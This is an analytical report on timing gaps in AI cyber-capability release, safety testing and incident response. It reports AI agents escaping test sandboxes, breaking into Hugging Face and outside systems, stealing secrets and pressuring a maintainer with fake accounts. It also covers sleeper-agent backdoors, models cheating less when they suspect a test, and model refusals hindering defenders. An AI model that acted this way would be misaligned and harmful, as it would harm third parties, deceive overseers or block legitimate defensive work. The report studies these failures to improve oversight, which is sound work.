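Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches, according to an Anthropic update quoted on longform.social. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. It credits this to checking each flaw before reporting it and including a demonstration. Its 15 projects received an average of eight reports each, about as many as the projects in Anthropic's search, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference. But KIberblick has an interest in praising its own method, and its projects may have been easier to work with.

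Anthropic's own review also causes delay. The company reports some flaws directly to maintainers but sends others to an outside firm, which must confirm them before the maintainer is told. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 had gone directly and 1,862 through a firm. About 28,000 other possible flaws had gone through neither route. When a real flaw must wait for a firm's review, the wait becomes a procedural window once an attacker can use the flaw. Other flaws had passed review but not yet reached maintainers, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity, so that delay is mostly ordinary slowness.

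Some maintainers ask Anthropic for reports that no outside firm has checked, and Anthropic had already sent out many of these when it launched a free scanner in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that projects can sign up for regular scans and that their maintainers check the results themselves. Maintainers get these reports sooner, but with more mistakes. The maintainer of curl received 45 reports and published 34. Of those, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, so either their checks filter out many mistaken reports or they are more generous than curl's maintainer.

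Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that they are of little use to attackers. But the figure would also be low if a head start had let defenders fix the flaws before attackers found them. To tell the two explanations apart, analysts could compare these flaws with equally serious ones that others found and that took as long to patch.

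### How long a head start can last

A developer controls only its own model. If a rival releases an equally capable one without effective safeguards, attackers no longer need to wait. Let *W* be the head start the developer chooses and *L* the time until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Then

effective head start = min(*W*, *L*)

and a developer that waits longer than *L* loses business without protecting anyone.

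For Mythos Preview, *L* was about five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later and had made it available to download by early September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but a US government assessment also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

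GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have nearly the same ability to build exploits. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Five months is slightly less than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues found best. In their game, the average flaw takes about ten weeks to patch and users take another nine to install the patch, so five months is barely enough. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had only about three months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. They may also be slower than software companies to install updates.

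If open-weight models are one to three months behind, as Valsorda estimates, future head starts would be even shorter. A developer could lengthen the head start by giving defenders access before it has finished preparing the model for sale. It could also have them prepare people and test systems in advance so they can start fixing flaws on the first day.

A jailbreak of the public version can also end the head start. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep its users from abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours before the launch and found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect and study successful jailbreaks.

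### Defenders outside the programme

One objection to staged release is that it protects a few large companies and leaves everyone else exposed. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced models for cyberdefence, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

Many people outside Project Glasswing still benefit because they use software that its partners repair. Firefox users, for example, get a safer browser with the next update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), programmer and writer Simon Willison supported the restriction because he thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

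Fixes to shared software don't help a company whose flaw is in a program it wrote itself. What happens to that company depends on which model the attacker has:

| Attacker's model | Outside defender's model | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | −1.5 rounds |
| Newer | Newer | −3.1 rounds |
| Newer | Older | −6.1 rounds |

As long as attackers are shut out too, the company is better off than it would be after a public release. It is worst off if attackers get the new model, or a similar one, while the company is still waiting for access. The objection is therefore weak at first and grows stronger as rival models catch up. Once GLM-5.3 was available to download, restricting Mythos protected outsiders much less, although they could also use GLM-5.3 for defence.

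The cohttp case shows how refusals can hinder maintainers. Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy with his own library, which did little harm because he could turn to a Chinese model, but a less experienced maintainer might have given up.

Access alone wouldn't help everyone. Murphy and Stone describe organisations that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government finding that only 19 per cent of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. Such organisations are unlikely to search their own code with an advanced model. They depend on others to find and fix flaws, and because they are slow to install the fixes, a patch made during the head start may even put them at risk by showing attackers where the flaw was.

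Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that in October 2026, besides the scanner for open-source projects, Anthropic started a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to people who defend industrial systems. Working through specialist firms makes sense where a system's operators couldn't use the model themselves.

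### What an announcement gives away

Attackers and rival developers learn from a public announcement that a model can do something new. Rivals may work harder on the same ability, which shortens *L*. Attackers may use the models they already have to search harder for flaws.

A secret programme would avoid this, but probably not for long. About 50 organisations would have to explain to their staff why they were suddenly fixing so many flaws, and the maintainers who received the reports would notice too. Secrecy would also prevent other defenders from preparing for the wave of patches by hiring people and speeding up their testing.

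Rivals probably learned little about the direction of progress from the announcement of Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, the best language models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, so any developer could have expected further gains. Some people didn't believe the announcement, and InfoQ (2026) describes a discussion in which commenters compared it with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 and asked whether it was marketing. Anthropic's evidence may still have persuaded Zhipu AI to invest more in finding software flaws, but we can't tell from GLM-5.3's release date, because nobody knows when the model would have appeared otherwise.

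Announcing particular flaws is more dangerous than announcing an ability, and Anthropic's ledger is designed to avoid doing so. At first, each entry contains only a date and a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Outsiders can't recover the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure deadline passes. In November 2026, when most of the flaws it had reported still had no known patch, Anthropic shortened that deadline to 30 days for serious flaws. If maintainers don't patch faster, more of these flaws will become public before there is a fix.

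### Preparing for the end date

If attackers know when the defenders' head start will end, they can prepare for that day. They could choose targets, break into networks in advance and list the systems that are usually patched late, then use the new model before defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities it can find.

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the developer commits to an end date before play begins and the attacker takes it into account, but the head start still helps. However, the game's attacker can't prepare targets and has no reason to wait, because it loses nothing by trying and using an exploit doesn't make it less likely to work next time. A real attacker who expects defenders to notice the first attack might well wait until a better model can find more flaws to use at once.

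Anthropic's release date was hard to predict. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company announced no plan for a commercial release when it introduced Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need, and it released Fable 5 a week later. An outsider reading those statements would probably have expected a longer wait. Partners may have known more, and so may the government and private testers who examined Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

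GLM-5.3 gave attackers a better opportunity to plan. Zhipu AI announced it as an open-weight model but limited it to trusted partners at first, so anyone could guess that a download would follow. If attackers had been waiting, serious attacks should have increased soon after the download appeared. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month later. This is only weak evidence against a prepared wave of attacks, because criminals who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, and investigators may not be able to tell which model they used.

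When defenders get early access to a powerful model, the start of that period may give attackers a stronger reason to act than its end. Because the start date is public, an attacker who has been saving a secret flaw in a browser or operating system knows that some 50 organisations are about to search that software with the model. The flaw is now less likely to stay usable if the attacker keeps saving it, which Axelrod and Iliev call a drop in persistence. In their model, the attacker should then use it sooner and for smaller gains.

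Google's figures show little sign of such a rush. From January to July 2026, attackers exploited about nine flaws per month that had no fix yet, compared with eight per month in 2025. That average could hide a short burst in April, and it may miss attackers who used their flaws quietly. A much better test would compare weekly counts for the software that Glasswing's partners were searching with counts for similar software they were not searching.

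## Gaps before, during and after safety evaluations

Restricting early access allows time for testing as well as for defence, but a test result describes a model only as it was when tested. Computer security has long faced a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a program checks that a user is allowed to change a file, and then changes it. If someone swaps the file in between, the program changes a file it never checked. Programmers call this a gap between the *time of check* and the *time of use*.

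In a program the gap may last a fraction of a second, and the programmer can often remove it by making the check and the use a single step. Nobody can do that with an AI model, because testing takes days or months and people then use the model for months more. The gap can open in four ways:

| Gap | What testers have checked | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Use before testing ends | Little or nothing yet | The new model, inside the company or in the test itself |
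| A test that is too short | What they could find in the time | A model that attackers can study for as long as they like |
| A change after the test | The old model, tool or safeguard | The new one |
| The wait for the next test | The model against the attacks known then | The same model against newer attacks |

Such a gap is a procedural window if, for example, the rules forbid staff to withdraw an approval before the next review or require testers to switch safeguards off. If a company could test again tomorrow but doesn't, the delay is ordinary slowness rather than a procedural window.

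### Use before testing is finished

Developers run a new model long before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different precautions for each stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring once staff use it, and protection against misuse at release. Some precautions therefore start after the model is already in use.

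Testing itself can cause harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and discovered the case in August, so it had approved the release without knowing what the early version had done.

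The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to someone else's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. By the time AISI identified the incident in July, selected partners had had Mythos 5 for at least three weeks.

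AISI's count of nine runs in 43, or 21 per cent, isn't comparable with the three break-ins that Anthropic's first search found in about 141,000 transcripts. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, not only break-ins.

These cases are good evidence of exposure. Testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard practice when measuring what a model can do, so the procedure removed a protection. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. Nothing suggests that any of the models timed an attack by waiting for a test. They were pursuing tasks that testers had set, at a moment the testers had chosen. An outside attacker would also have had trouble using these windows, since the dates of such tests are rarely public.

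Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raises concerns about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and about early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A developer may therefore learn how dangerous a model is only after staff have been running it for some time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Developers would then do part of the safety check before using the model.

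### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. A week-long test would have missed some of that model's dangerous abilities, which, according to one tester, came to light only two months in.

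A simple model shows how much. Suppose a particular danger takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that on each day they haven't found it, they are as likely to find it as on any other. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60):

| Length of test | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 14 days | 21% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 78% |

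An attacker working at the same pace after release has no deadline, and within a year would almost certainly (99.8 per cent) find what the testers had missed.

Better safeguards make short tests less informative. AISI's testers needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak a newer model as an older one, with the time required rising from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A two-hour test would have found the older model's weakness but missed the newer one's.

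A short test leaves users exposed, but it gives attackers little reason to time their attacks. Someone who needs two months to find a weakness will start as soon as the model is available and attack when ready. Having more time than the testers had is just as much of an advantage whether or not the attacker knows how long the test lasted.

### Changes after approval

The model that goes on sale may differ slightly from the one that testers saw. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the final one. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". Their general abilities may have been, but a small change can greatly affect a safeguard. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to AISI's jailbreak, for example, the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked.

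Even a recent evaluation may not test for the relevant problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automatic tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The exposure lasted only about three days, mostly because so many users complained.

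Agents also depend on tools that other people write and can change. In 2025 Check Point, a security company, found that the programming assistant Cursor asked users to approve the settings for such a tool only once. If a colleague with access to the same project later changed the settings, Cursor ran the altered version without asking again. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and on 29 July Cursor released a fix that asks for approval after every change. Check Point demonstrated the attack but did not report that criminals had used it.

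Criminals did exploit the same kind of trust two months later. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI agents send email, were harmless. The sixteenth, released on 17 September 2025, secretly copied every message to the tool's developer. Koi Security, which exposed the change later that month, called postmark-mcp the first malicious tool of its kind found in real use.

This comes closer to a timed attack than anything else in AI evaluation. The developer chose when to make the change, and making it after people had installed the tool would reach users who already trusted it. A malicious first version might have put off anyone who inspected the code before installing it. Still, the harmless versions don't prove that the developer planned the attack from the start. The developer had copied a legitimate company's tool and may have thought of abusing it only later.

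It is less clear that a procedure delayed the response. No rule stopped users from inspecting each new version, so most of them simply neglected to check. In an organisation that reviews its tools once a year and treats them as approved in between, the procedure itself would create the same gap. Automatic updates make the gap worse, because an approved tool can change without anyone there doing anything.

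### Waiting for the next test

An unchanged model can become less safe as attackers discover new techniques. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards every 90 days and each test catches every existing weakness. A weakness that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. An attacker who knows the schedule and controls when the weakness appears, for instance by altering a tool, can introduce it just after a test and have the full 90 days, twice the average. Surprise tests would remove this advantage.

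Results can go out of date much faster than that. In early November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice published evidence that AI models often kept cheating at a task even when it was obviously a test. Four days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presented evidence that a newly released model behaved differently.

Broader assessments also become outdated. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its monitoring and internal reviews keep the risk from its models low. Anthropic released new versions of its strongest models on 1 September and again in November. It tested those models, but testing one model doesn't by itself update an argument about the whole company.

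There is no public case of an attacker choosing the date of an attack because an AI developer had just finished testing or was about to start. Outsiders can see when a model is released and when a report is published, but usually not when the safeguards were last tested, which is what an attacker would need to know.

### Models trained to wait for a signal

A model could also pass its tests because the circumstances in which it misbehaves haven't arisen yet. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught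 a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

A longer test helps with such a model only if it includes the signal. Ninety days of testing in 2023 would find nothing if every prompt gave the true year.

A real model usually isn't told the date, so *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used a more natural signal. Its models changed their behaviour when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked better against this behaviour than against behaviour triggered by simpler signals, such as a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

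MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, later found a way to detect the first group of models without knowing the signal. They built a simple classifier that used the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt to predict whether it was about to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the classifier ranked the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers had created the behaviour themselves, and they warned that their method may have made it unusually easy to detect. Nobody knows whether the classifier would work as well on a model that had developed such behaviour by accident.

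These experiments show that passing a test, and even going through further safety training, would not rule out a commercial model starting to behave unsafely on a certain date, though none of them shows that a commercial model will do this.

### Whether a model knows it is in a test

A model that could recognise a test would need no special signal. AISI discusses the results of its tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

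The possibility of being tested came up in almost every run, but the figure doesn't show that the model was convinced or behaved differently as a result. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary work. If the model considers this possibility just as often when it is doing a real job, doing so doesn't help it tell tests from real work.

Suppose a model suspected it was being tested in 96 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real tasks, and that one task in a thousand was a test. Only about 2 per cent of its suspicions would be correct. Yet if it behaved well whenever it was suspicious, it would behave well in 96 per cent of tests and be unguarded in 95 per cent of real tasks. The test results would therefore mislead even if the model did not know when testing ended.

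It therefore matters how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour, but there is little evidence on that. Anthropic examined transcripts of its tests of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of them, a judging model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly reports whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that suspects a test and asks for clarification is much less worrying than one that hides what it would otherwise do.

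To measure a change in behaviour directly, peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

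The drop is large, but it comes from a single artificial task and a single added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change to the prompt from earlier work, and peralice describes the findings as tentative. The added line may also have reminded the model of the rules. A better comparison would include a third set of runs with a line that asks for honest work but doesn't mention a test. If cheating fell just as far, the model would be responding to the request and not to the prospect of being caught.

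Some models, then, can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is part of the third condition. No published case shows a model holding back during an evaluation and then causing harm afterwards. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists, among the limits of its argument, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### What a longer evaluation costs

Safety tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model fell short of the company's safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported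 its actions accurately. Both tests are directly relevant to the kind of incident that AISI had in July.

The decision also delayed any benefit from the model. Defenders had to keep using its predecessor until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The two models were similar and the delay lasted some weeks, so the loss was probably small compared with the benefit of avoiding an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

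The price isn't always small. Let *H* be the expected harm that testers would prevent by finding a danger before release, *c* the cost of each day that defenders wait, and *k* the average number of days needed to find the danger. Testing for *t* days is then worth

*H*(1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)) − *ct*

which is largest at *t* = *k* ln(*H*/*kc*), provided *H* is greater than *kc*. If it isn't, the wait costs more than the test is worth. With invented values for *H* and *c*:

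| *H* | *c* | *k* | Best length of test | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 60 days | 72 days | 70% |
| 200 | 2 | 60 days | 31 days | 40% |
| 200 | 1 | 10 days | 30 days | 95% |

When delay does twice as much harm, the best test is less than half as long. Delay could be that harmful if a rival's model had already reached attackers while defenders were still waiting for this one. Putting more testers on the model at once may be a better solution, as the last row shows. If they find the danger in 10 days on average instead of 60, the test can be much shorter and still catch more. Extra testers wouldn't help if the dangerous behavior starts only on a certain date, because everyone testing before then would miss it.

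Limiting a delay to the most dangerous use of a model also makes it less burdensome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that models will soon be able to build their own successors with little human help, each improving the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include a speed limit on this process. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

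The proposed wait applies to research on more capable models, so the developer could still give the new model to defenders or use it to repair its own systems. The wait harms defenders much less than an equally long delay before release, though they would still get each future model later.

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and delayed full internal use of another model. Amodei says the company moved staff to security during the training delay and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have exploited, but the work is a concrete benefit of waiting.

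Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, or fewer if other work would have filled some of that time anyway. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

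The shorter wait also looks weak as a period for testing. If a danger takes 60 days to find on average, testers would find it during the shorter wait about a fifth of the time, compared with 63 to 78 per cent for the wait that Amodei recommends. However, a shorter wait helps a company acting alone, which loses ground to rivals each time it waits, and Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the period. A law that bound every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least in the countries that adopted it.

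An outside attacker would find either wait hard to exploit, because it begins when training ends and companies seldom announce that date. Employees know the date, as would anyone who had already broken into the company's systems. A thief who copied the model during the wait could immediately use it for the research that the company had barred itself from doing.

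## Delays in detecting, stopping and reporting incidents

When testing misses a danger or itself causes harm, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices the problem and stops it. The response delay has four parts. Notifying others is a fifth step, which can happen before containment or long after it.

| Part | What ends it | Who can act | What procedure can hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
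| Detection | A warning reaches somebody | Monitoring staff, or an outsider who notices | Checking only a sample of records, or only after a task has finished |
| Triage | Somebody understands what the warning means | Engineer on duty | Rules that give the warning a low priority |
| Decision | Somebody orders a stop | Whoever has the authority | Waiting for a manager's approval |
| Containment | The harm stops | Engineers, hosting companies | Preserving evidence before shutting a system down |
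| Notice | Victims or officials know | Executives and lawyers | Legal review, confidentiality agreements |

Responders don't always take these steps in order, and may stop a system before they know what went wrong. Delays in notifying victims can prolong their exposure, because a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't begin its own response.

### What the usual figures measure

The best-known figures come from Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 report, which covers break-ins the company investigated in 2025. Kutscher reports that intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them (the *dwell time*), up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Help Net Security gives medians of about 9 days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider told the victim.

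Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The same report gives a median time from break-in to handover of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

The 14-day dwell time and the 22-second handover measure different things, so their ratio does not show how much faster attackers are than defenders. Mandiant found handovers in only 9 per cent of its investigations, while the dwell time covers all of them. The handover is so quick because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, but the second group may not use it immediately. In one case, about 70 minutes passed before it did anything by hand.

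Dwell time depends on attackers' actions as well as defenders' speed. If a gang encrypts a victim's files after 20 hours, the ransom note reveals the intrusion, and the dwell time is less than a day however poor the victim's monitoring was. Dwell time also ends at detection, so it excludes the time spent on triage, decisions and containment.

The handover figure is most useful for judging rules about triage. If a company allowed four hours before anybody looked at a routine malware warning, in 2022 it would often still have had time to remove the first intruder before the second group arrived. In the 70-minute case, the second group would have had almost three hours to work before anybody looked. Kutscher advises companies to treat such warnings as urgent.

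Log retention rules can also slow triage. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. The espionage intrusions had a median dwell time of 122 days, so with a 90-day limit, more than half would have gone undetected until after the logs of how they began were deleted.

### Three AI incidents compared

AI companies have published enough information to reconstruct parts of the delay in three sets of incidents. The first is an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. In the other two, AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems.

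| Part | Espionage campaign | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's first three test incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not published | 11 July 2026, when agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face | Earliest in April 2026; exact dates not published |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 23 July 2026 |
| Triage | The next ten days | OpenAI found the connection on 20 July | All three identified by 24 July |
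| Decision | Not published | 19 July | 23 July |
| Containment | Accounts banned as Anthropic found them; dates not published | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | Tests stopped on 23 July |
| Notice to victims | Dates not published | 20 July | 27 July |
| Public report | November 2025 | 21 July | 30 July |

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually detected them because of the volume of activity, but it doesn't say how long that took, so outsiders can't calculate the response delay.

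Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. In an example in the report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the result. At that speed, an account that stayed open for an extra day could have completed the cycle between 6 and 23 times.

When a company bans accounts one at a time, the attackers learn from the first ban that they have been noticed. Waiting to ban every account at once would keep the investigation secret, but would let the attackers keep using accounts the company already knew about. Anthropic banned accounts one at a time, and nothing in its report suggests that a rule made it wait.

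Closing the accounts may not have ended the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems, and those teams could have continued without Claude. The most important delay for those victims was therefore how long it took somebody to warn them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off as usual. Agents that were stuck on their tasks escaped the test environment and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers.

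OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates three of them:

- *Late May.* An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.
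- *5 July.* After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service that supplied their software. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The problem before the break-in was therefore more in triage and decision-making than in detection. The staff on call let the run continue two weeks before agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. Stopping that run alone might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later escaped through a different flaw in the rebuilt service. OpenAI would have had to keep the tests paused until somebody understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people leading the response in July did not know how significant the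 agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May.

This delay was probably not a procedural window. OpenAI mentions no rule that prevented on-call staff from stopping the run, so the staff seem to have misjudged the danger. But OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a system in such cases, which suggests people had been unsure.

### The response at Hugging Face and OpenAI

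Agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came just under 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the company's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

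A safety procedure did hinder Hugging Face's triage. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done, and they first tried leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

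This is a clear example of a safety rule limiting a defender's response. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost or whether the agents were still active, so it is unclear whether the refusals prolonged the exposure. The refusals could have prolonged it even after the agents were gone, because the company couldn't replace every stolen password and key until it knew which ones the agents had taken.

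OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when agents were attacking its own systems. The sequence that day shows what a few hours can cost:

| 19 July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

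More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a serious alert from its systems that monitor models' reasoning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

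OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and told the company that day, nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

### Anthropic's unnoticed incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The search uncovered the first three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

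Once Anthropic looked, it acted quickly. It triaged the incidents in a day and notified the victims in three more, including a weekend. But it had taken 12 to 16 weeks to detect the earliest incidents, depending on when in April they happened. The January case took until August because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

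The long delay was partly due to how Anthropic checked its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 1 per cent of runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance. Anthropic hasn't published the share it reviewed.

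Checking the runs afterwards would have been too late to stop the harm. They lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a real-time monitor would have had many chances to intervene. Anthropic has now built one that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

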